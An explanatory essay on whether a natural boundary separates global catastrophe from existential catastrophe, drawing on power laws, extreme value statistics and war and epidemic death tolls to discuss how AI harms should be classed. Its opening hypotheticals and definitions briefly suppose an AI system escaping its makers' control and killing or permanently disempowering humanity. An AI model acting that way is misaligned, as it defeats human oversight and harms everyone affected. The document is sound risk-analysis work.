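# Is there a natural line between catastrophe and existential catastrophe? Severity distributions, thresholds and AI risk

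## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

People who study large disasters usually sort them by size. Global catastrophes, which kill millions but leave survivors who can rebuild, are near the top of most schemes. Existential catastrophes, which end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects, are in a separate class above them. AI has made this sorting a practical matter because forecasters, companies and legislators now have to say which harms from AI count as catastrophic, and some researchers think those harms could extend to human extinction. People disagree about whether the boundary between the two classes marks a real difference or is just convenient.

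In one hypothetical disaster, an AI system that controls railway signals lets two trains collide, and 40 people die. In a second, someone uses an AI model to design a pathogen, and the epidemic kills 40 million. In a third, an AI system that its makers can no longer control kills everyone, roughly 8 billion people. The ratio between the first two death tolls is a million, far larger than the ratio of 200 between the second and third. Yet many people feel that the third disaster differs from the second in some further way, because nobody remains to mourn, rebuild or have children. Others think this feeling is a mistake and that the three disasters differ only in size.

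### Measuring a catastrophe

*Severity* means the size of the harm an event does, counted here in deaths unless stated otherwise. The three disasters have severities of 40, 40 million and 8 billion. Deaths are a crude measure because they leave out injury, poverty and lost freedom, but they allow comparisons between wars, epidemics and disasters caused by machines. Risk, as people ordinarily use the word, includes uncertainty as well as severity. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes the Society for Risk Analysis, which defines risk as "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences of an activity".

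The uncertain half needs a *severity distribution*, which describes how likely each level of severity is, given that an event occurs. If 90 of every 100 fatal AI accidents killed fewer than ten people, nine killed between ten and a thousand, and one killed more, those three shares would be a rough severity distribution. For AI, researchers have mostly had to ask experts for such numbers instead of counting events. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in several anonymous rounds and had them spread probability over five levels of harm for each of 24 risks. For the risk that AI systems acquire dangerous capabilities, the experts put 21.5 per cent on the top level over five years, assuming no new mitigations. The lowest level covers negligible harm, so this distribution includes the case where almost nothing happens,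 whereas the accident example covers only fatal accidents.

The *survival function*, P(S > s), gives the chance that an event's severity S exceeds some number s. (The name comes from the study of lifetimes, not from survivors of the disaster.) In the invented accident example, its value at 1,000 deaths is one in a hundred. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. Half of them killed more than 76,000, a tenth killed more than 6.5 million, and a hundredth killed more than 137.5 million, so the survival function is 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 at those tolls. The last figure depends heavily on the very largest events, since a hundredth of 72 is less than one. The function must reach zero at the world's population, because no disease can kill more people than are alive.

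*Expected harm* is the sum of each possible severity multiplied by its probability. A certainty of 40 deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of 40 million deaths and a one-in-200-million chance of 8 billion deaths all have an expected harm of 40. Someone who ranks risks by expected harm alone must treat the three as equally bad, and much of the disagreement is over whether that is reasonable. Expected harm is also an average, which can be far from the typical case. The mean toll in Cirillo and Taleb's collection is 4.9 million, about 64 times the median, because a few enormous plagues account for most of the deaths.

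Statisticians usually plot severities that differ this much on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the number of deaths by ten. On a linear axis one metre long, running from zero to 8 billion deaths, the epidemic that kills 40 million would be five millimetres from the left end and the train crash five nanometres from it, less than the width of a virus. On a logarithmic axis starting at one death, the crash is 1.6 steps along, the epidemic 7.6 and the death of everyone 9.9, so a reader can see all three.

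On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the distance from 4 billion deaths to 8 billion is the same as the distance from 40 to 80. This compresses differences at the right-hand end. If each tenfold step is a centimetre wide, an event that leaves 10,000 people alive and an event that leaves nobody alive are about five nanometres apart. A curve may therefore look smooth all the way to the edge of the plot whether or not the last few thousand lives matter in some special way.

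### Lines on the scale

A *cut point* is any severity at which a definition, a law or a priority rule starts treating events differently. The survey by Saeri and colleagues has one at a million deaths, where harm goes from "severe" to "catastrophic". MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* defines all five levels of the survey's scale. The train crash falls on the third level, which covers 1 to 99 casualties. The epidemic and the end of humanity both fall on the fifth, which runs from a million deaths to an "existential threat to humanity".

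A *casualty threshold* is a cut point set at a fixed number or share of deaths. For example, a rule might require a company to notify the government once an accident kills 50 people. A cut point can also be defined without a number, such as "the smallest toll from which civilisation could not recover", though nobody knows where on the axis that toll falls.

The *extinction cutoff* is the cut point at the death of all humans, or of so many that the species cannot continue. A disaster that leaves 10,000 people in one fertile valley probably falls short of the cutoff, but one that leaves the same number scattered singly across the continents may reach it.

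An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they reach and whether the victims can recover, and reserved "existential" for those that reach all of humankind and allow no recovery. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would qualify even if it killed few people. So would a case described in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), in which a superintelligent AI takes control of the future and keeps some humans alive much as humans keep giant pandas.

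*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists three endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence over the future) and argues that they do not lie on a single scale of damage. A large and healthy population could be permanently powerless, while a disaster with an extraordinary death toll could leave survivors able to recover. If this is right, an existential catastrophe could fall almost anywhere on a scale of deaths, and the scale would not show how it differs in kind from other catastrophes, if it does. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys rival definitions of the term because "it is not completely clear what this notion amounts to".

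### The argument against lines

With these terms in place, the case against drawing any line runs as follows.

1. Catastrophes come in all sizes, with no visible break between the small and the large.
2. Harm from AI will follow the same pattern.
3. Badness rises with severity without a jump.
4. So every cut point is arbitrary.
5. So people who compare risks should drop cut points and weight each event by a smooth function of its severity.

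The first step is the *frequency claim*, the third is the *value claim*, and the fourth is the *line claim*. They are easy to confuse because someone who says disasters "form a continuum" may mean any of them.

The frequency claim is about how often things happen. Its classic support comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and meteorologist who counted war deaths in the early twentieth century. He found that wars become rarer as they become deadlier, along a single regular curve called a power law. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, take this to imply that large wars may simply be scaled-up small ones. Whether power laws fit other disasters is disputed. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reports a reanalysis of Cirillo and Taleb's epidemic data in which distributions with much thinner tails fitted equally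 well. But that dispute is about how fast the curve falls, and a curve can fall fast without having a gap.

The second step applies the pattern to AI. It needs separate support because the records of wars and plagues contain no AI disasters. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that AI risks "span a spectrum" from harm to individuals up to threats to civilisation. Their spectrum classifies what could happen but does not show how often harms of each size would occur. Saeri and colleagues state that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

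The value claim is about how bad outcomes are, so counts of past events don't bear on it directly. Deaths come in whole numbers, so badness always rises in steps, and a "jump" here means a step far out of proportion to those just before it. If the deaths of the last few thousand people were enormously worse than the deaths of the few thousand before them, as the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison suggests, the value claim would be false at the extinction cutoff even if it held everywhere else. The claim can also hold if badness curves sharply upward as deaths increase, in which case very large disasters would count for far more than their share of deaths.

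The line claim follows from the value claim only if nothing except a jump in badness could justify a line, a premise people seldom state. Someone might reject that premise and defend a cut point because it is easy to verify, or because a government can no longer respond beyond it.

The last step is to propose an alternative using a *severity weight*, a function w(s) that sets how much an event of severity s counts when people compare risks. With w(s) = s, each death counts the same and the comparison reduces to expected harm. A weight that rises faster than s gives extra importance to large disasters, and one that jumps at 8 billion deaths reintroduces the extinction cutoff.

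### Why the first claim does not give the second

A river illustrates the difference between the frequency claim and the value claim. Suppose a town lies behind a dike six metres high. Over the centuries the water has peaked at every height from one metre to seven, high peaks more rarely than low ones, and a graph of the peaks shows no break at six metres or anywhere else. The frequency claim therefore holds for the river. But while the streets stay dry when the water peaks at 5.9 metres, a little above six metres it comes over the dike and the town floods. A line drawn at six metres is therefore far from arbitrary, though nobody could find it by studying the river levels without also looking at the dike.

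In this comparison, the water level stands for the number of deaths and the damage for how bad those deaths are. The example shows that a smooth record of death tolls cannot rule out a sudden jump in badness, like the jump in damage when water tops a dike. Whether there is such a jump is a claim about value that needs its own argument. A gap in the record would not establish one either. If no disaster had ever killed between one million and one billion people, badness might still rise evenly across that range.

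Real dikes also show that people can choose a line when the record has no break. Dutch engineers, as Cirillo and Taleb mention, used the statistics of extreme sea levels to decide how high and strong to build theirs. They chose the height by asking how much safety the people behind the dikes needed. Once the dikes were built, it mattered whether the water rose above that height.

### Who has a stake

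If the line claim is true, it most weakens the position of those who give extinction priority. Bostrom described the worst disasters in human experience, including the world wars and the Black Death, as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" compared with the fate of the species. He added that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable. He later proposed that people acting for the general good should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. This rule depends on a sharp division between outcomes. In a passage quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, Bostrom grants that the concept of existential catastrophe becomes less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are.

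Critics of this priority think it devalues mass death short of extinction. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call the distinction between existential and catastrophic risks "hazy and arbitrary" and complain that it downgrades every catastrophe not classed as existential. They think nobody understands societies well enough to say which catastrophes would alter humanity's course, since a disaster that kills 40 million could start a chain of failures that ends in extinction. This is their main reason, and it has little to do with smooth badness, although their complaint sounds like the line claim. They object to drawing a line between *risks* in advance, without being able to see where each risk leads. They are much more comfortable with a line between *outcomes*. They accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and they recommend studying extinction risks and catastrophic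 risks as separate subjects.

Anyone drafting a duty to report accidents needs a cut point, whatever philosophers conclude about badness, because the duty either applies to a given accident or does not. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for risks that affect about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, while Saeri and colleagues used it for anything above a million deaths or a comparable loss. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030. For comparison, Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by the same date, at least one of which used a threshold of 800 million deaths. The different thresholds explain some of that gap, though the panels and questions also differed.

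## Heavy-tailed distributions and why they contain no natural cut point

According to the frequency claim, catastrophes come in all sizes, with no visible break in the distribution of their severity. The strongest version is that severity follows a power law, the kind of curve Richardson found for wars. A power law has the same shape at every size, so studying the curve could not reveal a special severity. Many smooth curves lack this property, but the argument against a natural line does not depend on it.

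### Quantities with and without a typical size

Many quantities cluster around a typical value. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the example of human height. Most adults are about 180 cm tall, and the tallest and shortest men on record differ by a factor of only 4.8. Heights roughly follow a *normal distribution*, the bell curve, in which values far from the average almost never occur. City populations vary far more. New York has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest American town.

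An *exponential distribution* has a longer tail but still has a typical size. Suppose the death toll S of a disaster is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1,000, so that P(S > s) = e^(−s/1,000). About one disaster in 22,000 would kill more than 10,000 people. A disaster would effectively never kill more than 100,000, since the chance is about one in 10^43.

In a *power law*, the survival function is a power of s:

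P(S > s) = (s/m)^(−α), for s ≥ m

Here m is the smallest severity at which the law holds, and α is the tail exponent. If m is 1,000 and α is 1, a tenth of the disasters kill more than 10,000 people, a hundredth kill more than 100,000 and a thousandth kill more than a million, with each tenfold step in severity dividing the chance by ten. On log-log axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −α. Power laws are the best-known *heavy-tailed* distributions, those whose survival functions fall more slowly than any exponential.

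### Why no severity stands out

Suppose a disaster has already killed more than s people. The chance that it kills more than twice as many is

P(S > 2s | S > s) = (2s/m)^(−α) ÷ (s/m)^(−α) = 2^(−α)

Both s and m cancel, so the chance of doubling is the same at every severity. With α = 1, half of the disasters that kill more than 1,000 people also kill more than 2,000, and half of those that kill more than a million also kill more than 2 million. Someone shown a stretch of the curve without numbers on the axes could not tell whether it covered thousands of deaths or millions. Statisticians call this property *scale-freeness*. The exponential curve lacks it, because its chance of doubling falls from 37 per cent at 1,000 deaths to 0.005 per cent at 10,000.

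Newman proves that only power laws are scale-free. The proof uses the *density* p(s), which is the rate at which the survival function falls at s. It assumes that multiplying s by any factor b multiplies the density by an amount that depends only on b, so p(bs) = g(b)p(s). Setting s = 1 gives g(b) = p(b)/p(1). Differentiating with respect to b and then setting b = 1 gives s·p′(s) = −k·p(s), where k is a constant, and the only solutions are powers of s.

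Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, concludes from the same property that there is no "typical" collapse or disaster. He takes the average size of all events above some size K and examines the ratio of that average to K as K grows. For normal and exponential distributions, the ratio approaches 1. For a power law with α above 1, it approaches α/(α − 1), which is 3 when α is 1.5. With that α, disasters that kill more than a million people kill 3 million on average, and those that kill more than 10 million kill 30 million on average.

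Taleb therefore objects to forecasts that treat "disaster" as something that either happens or does not, because they leave out how far the harm exceeds the threshold. This is a good reason not to measure danger by the chance of crossing a threshold. It is a weaker objection to a reporting duty, which needs a cut point anyway.

Scale-freeness also has limits at both ends. The law does not hold below m, and with 8 billion people alive, a death toll above 4 billion cannot double.

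### Three ways of writing the exponent

The exponent α used here is that of the survival function. Physicists usually report the exponent of the density, which is α + 1 because differentiating the survival function gives a density proportional to s^(−(α+1)). They often call this exponent α too. Specialists in extreme values report the *shape parameter* ξ = 1/α, which is larger when the tail is heavier.

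Newman gives a density exponent of 1.80 for wars between 1816 and 1980, with size measured by battle deaths relative to the combined population of the countries at war. The survival exponent is therefore 0.80 and the shape parameter is 1.25, which means that 16 per cent of wars above a given size are more than ten times that size. Mistaking 1.80 for the survival exponent would give 1.6 per cent.

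### When the largest events dominate

Dividing the severity axis into tenfold bands (1,000 to 10,000 deaths, 10,000 to 100,000, and so on) shows which events contribute most to expected harm. Events in each band are ten times as deadly as those in the band below and 10^α times as rare, so each band contributes 10^(1−α) times as much as the one below. If α is above 1, the contributions shrink as severity rises and add up to a finite mean, αm/(α − 1). If α is 1, every band contributes the same amount, and if α is below 1, the contributions grow. In these last two cases, the mean would be infinite if severity had no upper bound.

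By the same reasoning, the average of a higher power of severity, S^p, is finite only if α is greater than p, or equivalently if ξ is less than 1/p. When α is between 1 and 2, the mean exists but the variance is infinite, so the usual margins of error around an average no longer work.

Since no disaster can kill more people than are alive, real death tolls always have a finite mean. Suppose severities follow a power law from 1,000 deaths up to 8 billion, where the curve stops, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to one. For α other than 1, the share of expected deaths that comes from events above x is

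(H^(1−α) − x^(1−α)) ÷ (H^(1−α) − m^(1−α))

where H is 8 billion and m is 1,000. For α = 1 it is ln(H/x) ÷ ln(H/m).

| Tail exponent α | Mean deaths per event | Share of expected deaths from events above 10 million | Share from events above 800 million | How often an event exceeds 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 million | 96% | 68% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1 | 15,900 | 42% | 14% | 1 in 890,000 |
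| 1.5 | 3,000 | 1% | 0.08% | 1 in 740 million |

In the middle row, each tenfold band contributes equally. There are 6.9 such bands between 1,000 and 8 billion, so the top one, from 800 million up, contributes 1/6.9, or 14 per cent.

All three curves are equally smooth, and the frequency claim is true of each, but the exponent determines whether the largest events account for most expected deaths. If preventing a death took the same effort at any scale, someone trying to reduce expected deaths would put most of their effort into disasters that kill over a tenth of humanity with α = 0.5, but could almost ignore those disasters with α = 1.5. People who agree that harm comes in all sizes can therefore still disagree about which sizes matter most.

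The starting point of the curve also matters, though much less when the tail is very heavy. If the power law began at a million deaths instead of 1,000, events killing more than 800 million people would account for 69 per cent of expected deaths for α = 0.5, 26 per cent for α = 1 and 2.4 per cent for α = 1.5.

Heavy tails also make averages of past events misleading. Suppose α is 0.5 and a historian has a record of 100 disasters. There is a 93 per cent chance that none of them killed more than 800 million people. Such records average about 890,000 deaths per disaster, less than a third of the true mean. In the remaining 7 per cent of cases, at least one disaster killed more than 800 million people, which by itself lifts the average above 8 million. Longer records help less than one might hope because the largest of n events grows roughly as n^(1/α), as Newman shows. With α = 0.5, a record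 ten times as long typically has a largest event a hundred times as deadly.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, estimate that the true mean toll of large conflicts is at least 1.5 times the average in the historical record.

### The statistician's own threshold

Few records follow a power law all the way down, so statisticians often fit a curve only to events above some threshold u. The standard curve for this purpose is the *generalized Pareto distribution*. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, explain that under mild conditions the amount by which events exceed a high enough threshold approximately follows it, whatever the distribution looks like lower down:

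P(S − u > x | S > u) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter σ sets the scale of the curve, and ξ sets its shape. If ξ is positive, the tail behaves like a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential, and if ξ is negative, severity has a finite maximum. An analyst can therefore estimate the type of tail from the data instead of assuming a power law.

The threshold u resembles a cut point, since the analyst sets aside everything below it. But if the model holds above u, raising the threshold does not change the shape of the tail. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) gives a short derivation. For a higher threshold v, the chance of exceeding v by more than x is the chance of passing v + x divided by the chance of passing v:

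(1 + ξ(v + x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ) ÷ (1 + ξ(v − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ) = (1 + ξx/(σ + ξ(v − u)))^(−1/ξ)

If the excess of deaths over a threshold u follows a generalized Pareto distribution with shape ξ and scale σ, then the excess over a higher threshold v follows another with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). For a power law with α = 1 that starts at 1,000 deaths, ξ is 1 and σ is 1,000. Raising the threshold to 10,000 raises σ to 10,000 and leaves ξ at 1.

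In practice, the choice of threshold still affects the estimate. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing one, all of which face the same trade-off. Setting the threshold too high leaves few events to fit, while setting it too low includes ordinary events that distort the estimate of the tail. Cirillo and Taleb settled on 25,000 deaths for their war data, which kept 331 of 565 conflicts. Another analyst might reasonably have picked 30,000 and, if the model is right, would be estimating the same ξ.

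Policy thresholds do not have this property. If a legislature raises a reporting threshold from 50 deaths to 500, companies no longer have to report an accident that kills 200, even if a single curve describes accidents of all sizes well. The position of a legal threshold needs its own justification because it determines what people have to do, whereas a statistician's threshold only selects the data used to estimate the curve's shape.

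### Curves that pass for power laws

In a *lognormal distribution*, the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve. This distribution arises when many independent factors multiply together. An epidemic's toll might behave this way if it depended on how many people were exposed, what share of them caught the disease and what share of those died. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, a power law's density is a straight line and a lognormal's is a parabola, but a short enough piece of a parabola looks straight. In Newman's example, 100 numbers that each vary up or down by a factor of about 2.7 are multiplied together, and the curve in the product's distribution becomes apparent only when the data span more than four powers of ten.

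A *power law with a cutoff* is even harder to recognise from small events. Its density is a power law multiplied by e^(−s/c), where s is the size of the event and c is the size around which the tail begins to fall off sharply. If c is 100 million deaths, this factor is 0.99 at a million deaths and 0.00005 at a billion, so the cutoff would barely be visible in a record whose largest events killed a few million people. Forest fires follow a somewhat similar pattern. In a simple computer model that Newman describes, fire sizes follow a power law until they approach the size of the whole forest, where the distribution drops off, and the sizes of real fires show a similar drop.

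Researchers long looked for power laws by fitting a straight line to data plotted on logarithmic axes. This method is unreliable even when the data do follow a power law. Newman generated a million random numbers from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5, and a least-squares line through their histogram gave 2.26. A better estimate of the survival exponent from n events above m is n ÷ Σ ln(sᵢ/m), where sᵢ is the severity of each event. Adding one converts this to an estimate of the density exponent, which was 2.500 for the same numbers.

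Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, turned this estimate into what became the standard test. It has three steps.

1. Try different starting points m, fit the exponent for each, and keep the m at which the fitted curve comes closest to the data. Closeness here means the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.
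2. Generate a thousand or more artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit each of them in the same way, and count how many lie further from their own fitted curve than the real data do. If the share is a tenth or less, reject the power law.
3. Compare the power law with rival curves by asking which makes the observed data more probable, and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

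The third step is necessary because small samples easily pass the second. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three looked roughly straight on a logarithmic plot. At that sample size, the second step could not reliably reject a power law for any of them.

They then tested 24 real data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seven failed, including earthquakes and forest fires. Of the 17 that passed, only the frequency of words in *Moby Dick* had no plausible alternative to a power law. The tests ruled out the lognormal for just one of the 24, the sizes of web downloads, and could not distinguish it from a power law for wars or terrorist attacks.

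A researcher who only wants to describe past events can often accept that uncertainty, because the curves nearly coincide where there are data. But Clauset and colleagues warn that fitted curves indistinguishable within the data may give enormously different estimates when extrapolated to rarer and larger events, and those are the events that matter most for extinction.

The tests can also err in the other direction. Sormunen, Leskelä and Saramäki (2024), in *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions*, took random subsamples of data that followed a power law, and the standard test wrongly rejected a large fraction of them. A method based on extreme value theory recognised the power laws but was poor at distinguishing them from lognormals. The subsampling imitates practice in biology and network science. Events go missing from historical records less randomly,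 so it is unclear how far the result applies to records of disasters. Researchers still use the standard test. For example, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) applies it to cyber risks for insurers, with the lognormal and the power law with a cutoff as the alternatives.

### Smoothness without a power law

The argument against lines can survive most of these doubts, because its claim about frequency requires only a continuous severity distribution, not a power law. The survival function would be flat between two sizes if no events occurred between them, and it would drop vertically at any size that many events shared exactly. A curve with neither feature is continuous, whether its tail is heavy or thin.

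If deaths from disasters follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 3 in the natural logarithm, a disaster that kills more than 10,000 people has a 72 per cent chance of killing more than 20,000. The chance of doubling falls to 53 per cent at a million deaths and 32 per cent at a billion. The distribution is not scale-free, because this chance depends on the size already reached, but it falls gradually, and no size is an obvious place to draw a line.

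Continuity is a weaker claim than scale-freeness because it allows the curve to bend. A power law with a cutoff bends around c, and Newman suspects that the figures for family names and website visits follow two power laws with slightly different slopes. If harm from AI had a bend at 100 million deaths, that size would be special in one sense, because larger disasters would be much rarer than we would predict from the smaller ones. But they would not necessarily be worse out of proportion to their size.

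Continuity is also hard to check at the top of a record, where events are few and gaps appear by chance. Because a power law is scale-free, the chance that the deadliest disaster in a record killed more than ten times as many people as the second-deadliest is 10^(−α), which is 10 per cent for α = 1 and 32 per cent for α = 0.5. A record in which one catastrophe is far deadlier than all the others can therefore come from a distribution with no gap.

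## What the death tolls of wars and pandemics show

The best evidence for the frequency claim comes from wars and epidemics, whose death tolls range from a few thousand to more than a hundred million. Researchers have fitted heavy-tailed distributions to several datasets of these events, and most of the estimated tail exponents lie between 0.5 and 0.75. With exponents that low, a few enormous events account for most of the deaths. But the datasets differ in what they count, and researchers still disagree about where one war ends and the next begins and whether great wars have become rarer since 1945.

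### Wars

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested Richardson's power law on 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003. The data come from the Correlates of War project, which counts combatants killed in battle and leaves out wars with fewer than 1,000 such deaths. The Second World War is the deadliest, with 16.6 million. Clauset's fitted power law starts at 7,061 battle deaths, which leaves 51 wars in the tail. The density exponent is 1.53 ± 0.07, so α is 0.53. At that exponent, 30 per cent of the wars above any given size in the tail are also above ten times that size.

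The curve easily passed the standard test for power laws, with 78 per cent of the artificial data sets fitting it worse than the real wars did. This is weak support, because the test cannot reliably reject a wrong curve even with 100 events, and here there are only 51.

Below 7,061 deaths the curve bends slightly, and Clauset suggests that different processes may produce the smaller wars. Richardson found a sharper bend. Fagan, Knight and colleagues report in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) that he needed two power laws to cover everything from murders to world wars, with α at about 1.4 for quarrels that killed up to 1,000 people and about 0.5 for larger ones. Quarrels occurred on both sides of the bend, so it does not mark a gap in their sizes.

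Cirillo and Taleb used a much longer and looser record of 565 conflicts, from Boudicca's revolt in AD 60 to the war against Islamic State, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They counted civilians as well as soldiers, and included civil wars and the violence of Stalin's and Mao's regimes against their own citizens. In their data the Second World War killed 73 million people, more than four times Clauset's figure. For the 331 conflicts above 25,000 deaths they estimated ξ at 1.50, with a standard error of 0.12, which makes α about 0.67. For conflicts since 1500, where the sources are better, the estimate of α is 0.71. The tails of the two records are fairly similar, considering how much the records differ in period, type of conflict and method of counting.

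### Epidemics and other disasters

For disease, Cirillo and Taleb fitted the same kind of curve to the 25 epidemics in their collection that killed more than 200,000 people. They found a ξ of 1.62, or an α of 0.62, but the standard error on ξ was 0.52. An ordinary 95 per cent interval for ξ runs from 0.6 to 2.6, so α could be between 0.4 and 1.7. The largest epidemics dominate the total if α is below 1, but we can't tell from these data whether it is. The same uncertainty helps explain why other analysts could fit thinner tails to the same epidemics.

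To check whether bad record-keeping could change their result, Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 copies of the data in which every toll varied at random by up to 20 per cent, and ξ stayed above 1 in all of them. This check covers errors in the recorded tolls, but not the uncertainty that the standard error measures, which arises because a different handful of great plagues could easily have occurred.

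*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) analyses a larger record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, with death counts for 182 of them. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments ended many later epidemics. They studied *intensity*, which is deaths per year divided by the world's population, because total deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive, while a yearly rate has no such ceiling. They estimated ξ at 1.40 and the tail exponent at 0.71, with a good fit across almost four powers of ten.

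Epidemics rank differently by intensity than by severity. In Cirillo and Taleb's table, the third plague pandemic killed 18.5 million people between 1855 and 1960, while the Russian flu killed a million in 1889 and 1890. The flu was still more than twice as intense, because its deaths fell within two years. So the figure of 0.71 is evidence that epidemics have a heavy tail, but it isn't an estimate of the exponent for death tolls.

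In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and measured each event by the share of humanity it killed. Eight famines, five wars and four epidemics each killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population in under a decade. Eleven of these 17 events happened after 1500, about two per century. The chance of losing more than a share r of the population falls roughly as 1/r (α is about 1), so losses of at least 10 per cent should come about once in five centuries.

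This exponent is rough. The usual standard error for 17 events would be about 0.24, and a rate of one 10 per cent loss in five centuries implies only about one such event since 1500. The ten-year limit may also thin the tail by excluding drawn-out conflicts with some of the highest tolls. The 1/r rule fails below 1 per cent. Losses of at least 0.1 per cent have occurred about 0.08 times a year, less than half the rate it predicts. Steinhardt suggests that the true curve may be lognormal or that the records may miss many of the smaller disasters.

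The table converts each estimate to α. For any size far enough into the tail, the last column shows what share of the events above that size also exceed ten times that size.

| Record | Measure | Events in the tail | α | Share exceeding ten times a given size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 | Battle deaths | 51 | 0.53 | 30% |
| Conflicts of all kinds, AD 60–2015 | All deaths | 331 | 0.67 | 21% |
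| Epidemics, 429 BC–2020 | All deaths | 25 | 0.62 | 24% |
| Epidemics, 1600–1945 | Deaths per year per head of world population | 151 | 0.71 | 19% |
| Losses above 1% in under a decade | Share of world population | 17 | About 1 | 10% |

### How an ordinary war becomes a great one

A smooth curve could still include two kinds of war, small ones and large ones, whose sizes overlap. Evidence on how wars grow makes this less likely. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) asked whether the deadliest wars start with heavier fighting, last longer, or become more intense as they go on. For armed conflicts worldwide from 1946 to 2008, they divided each conflict's estimated battle deaths in one year by those in the previous year to get an *escalation factor*. If deaths rise from 2,000 to 10,000, the factor is 5.

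In civil wars, the recorded number of deaths is the same as in the previous year 44 per cent of the time, partly because the data set often spreads a total evenly over several years. The other year-to-year changes vary widely. In each further year of fighting, there is about a 10 per cent chance that deaths roughly double and a 1 per cent chance that they grow at least tenfold. Hundredfold increases also occur. Falls are about as common as rises of the same size.

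Because the factors multiply, a few bad years can make a war many times deadlier. Suppose a war kills 2,000 people in its first year and the next three factors are 5, 4 and 3. The yearly tolls are then 2,000, 10,000, 40,000 and 120,000, for a total of 172,000. If the fighting had stayed at its first-year level, the war would have killed 8,000 people over the same four years.

When a civil war kills more than about 500 people a year, the fighting tends to ease, and this tendency grows stronger as the yearly toll rises. By contrast, the fighting in an interstate war seems as likely to grow as to shrink, however many people it is already killing. Clauset and colleagues suggest that rebels have less capacity to keep escalating than states, which can tax, conscript and call on allies.

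Clauset and colleagues then simulated wars by drawing a duration, a first-year toll and a series of escalation factors from the data. The simulated civil wars closely matched the sizes of real ones. When they kept the simulated fighting at its first-year level, too few civil wars killed between 1,000 and 100,000 people, and interstate wars did not grow large enough. The interstate simulations needed more guesswork, because first-year tolls were missing for most of those wars. The researchers instead multiplied the tolls of civil wars by 20, and they got the best match by also amplifying the escalation factors.

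If they are right, great wars are mostly ordinary wars in which the fighting kept escalating, and they don't typically start with intense fighting or last unusually long. This supports a continuum better than the fitted curves alone, because it means the same process can produce a war of almost any size and nobody could reliably tell at the outbreak which wars would become enormous. In simulations of a hypothetical civil war in the United States beginning in 2025, the most common toll was about 10,000 battle deaths, but most tolls ranged from 1,000 to a million.

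The evidence is weaker for the wars that matter most here. The data on escalation in interstate wars consist of 97 yearly changes in 18 wars, none comparable to the world wars. Applying the model to the world wars therefore assumes that they escalated in the same way as the 18 in the data.

Research on single wars has also used power laws. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) starts from a model in which groups of fighters merge and break apart. The model predicts that the number of deaths per event follows a power law. The paper fits a power law to both wars but, by design, does not compare it with other distributions, so it adds a possible mechanism but little independent evidence about the shape of the distribution.

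### Where one war ends and another begins

A death toll depends on what historians treat as a single event. Cirillo and Taleb point out that the Mongol invasions and the Hundred Years' War are names that historians gave to many campaigns spread over generations. Counting several medium-sized wars as one enormous war tends to make the tail of the distribution heavier, and splitting them tends to make it lighter. An analyst could divide every conflict into pieces of at most 25 years, but Cirillo and Taleb object that choosing 25 rather than 17 would be arbitrary.

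It is also unclear how to count the world wars. Fagan and colleagues ask whether the fronts of the Second World War should count separately, or whether both world wars were just the more active periods of one long conflict, a view that might seem more natural in Russia or China than in Britain or America. Epidemics are also hard to separate. Marani and colleagues merged outbreaks of the same disease that overlapped in time, so they count several European plagues of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries as one.

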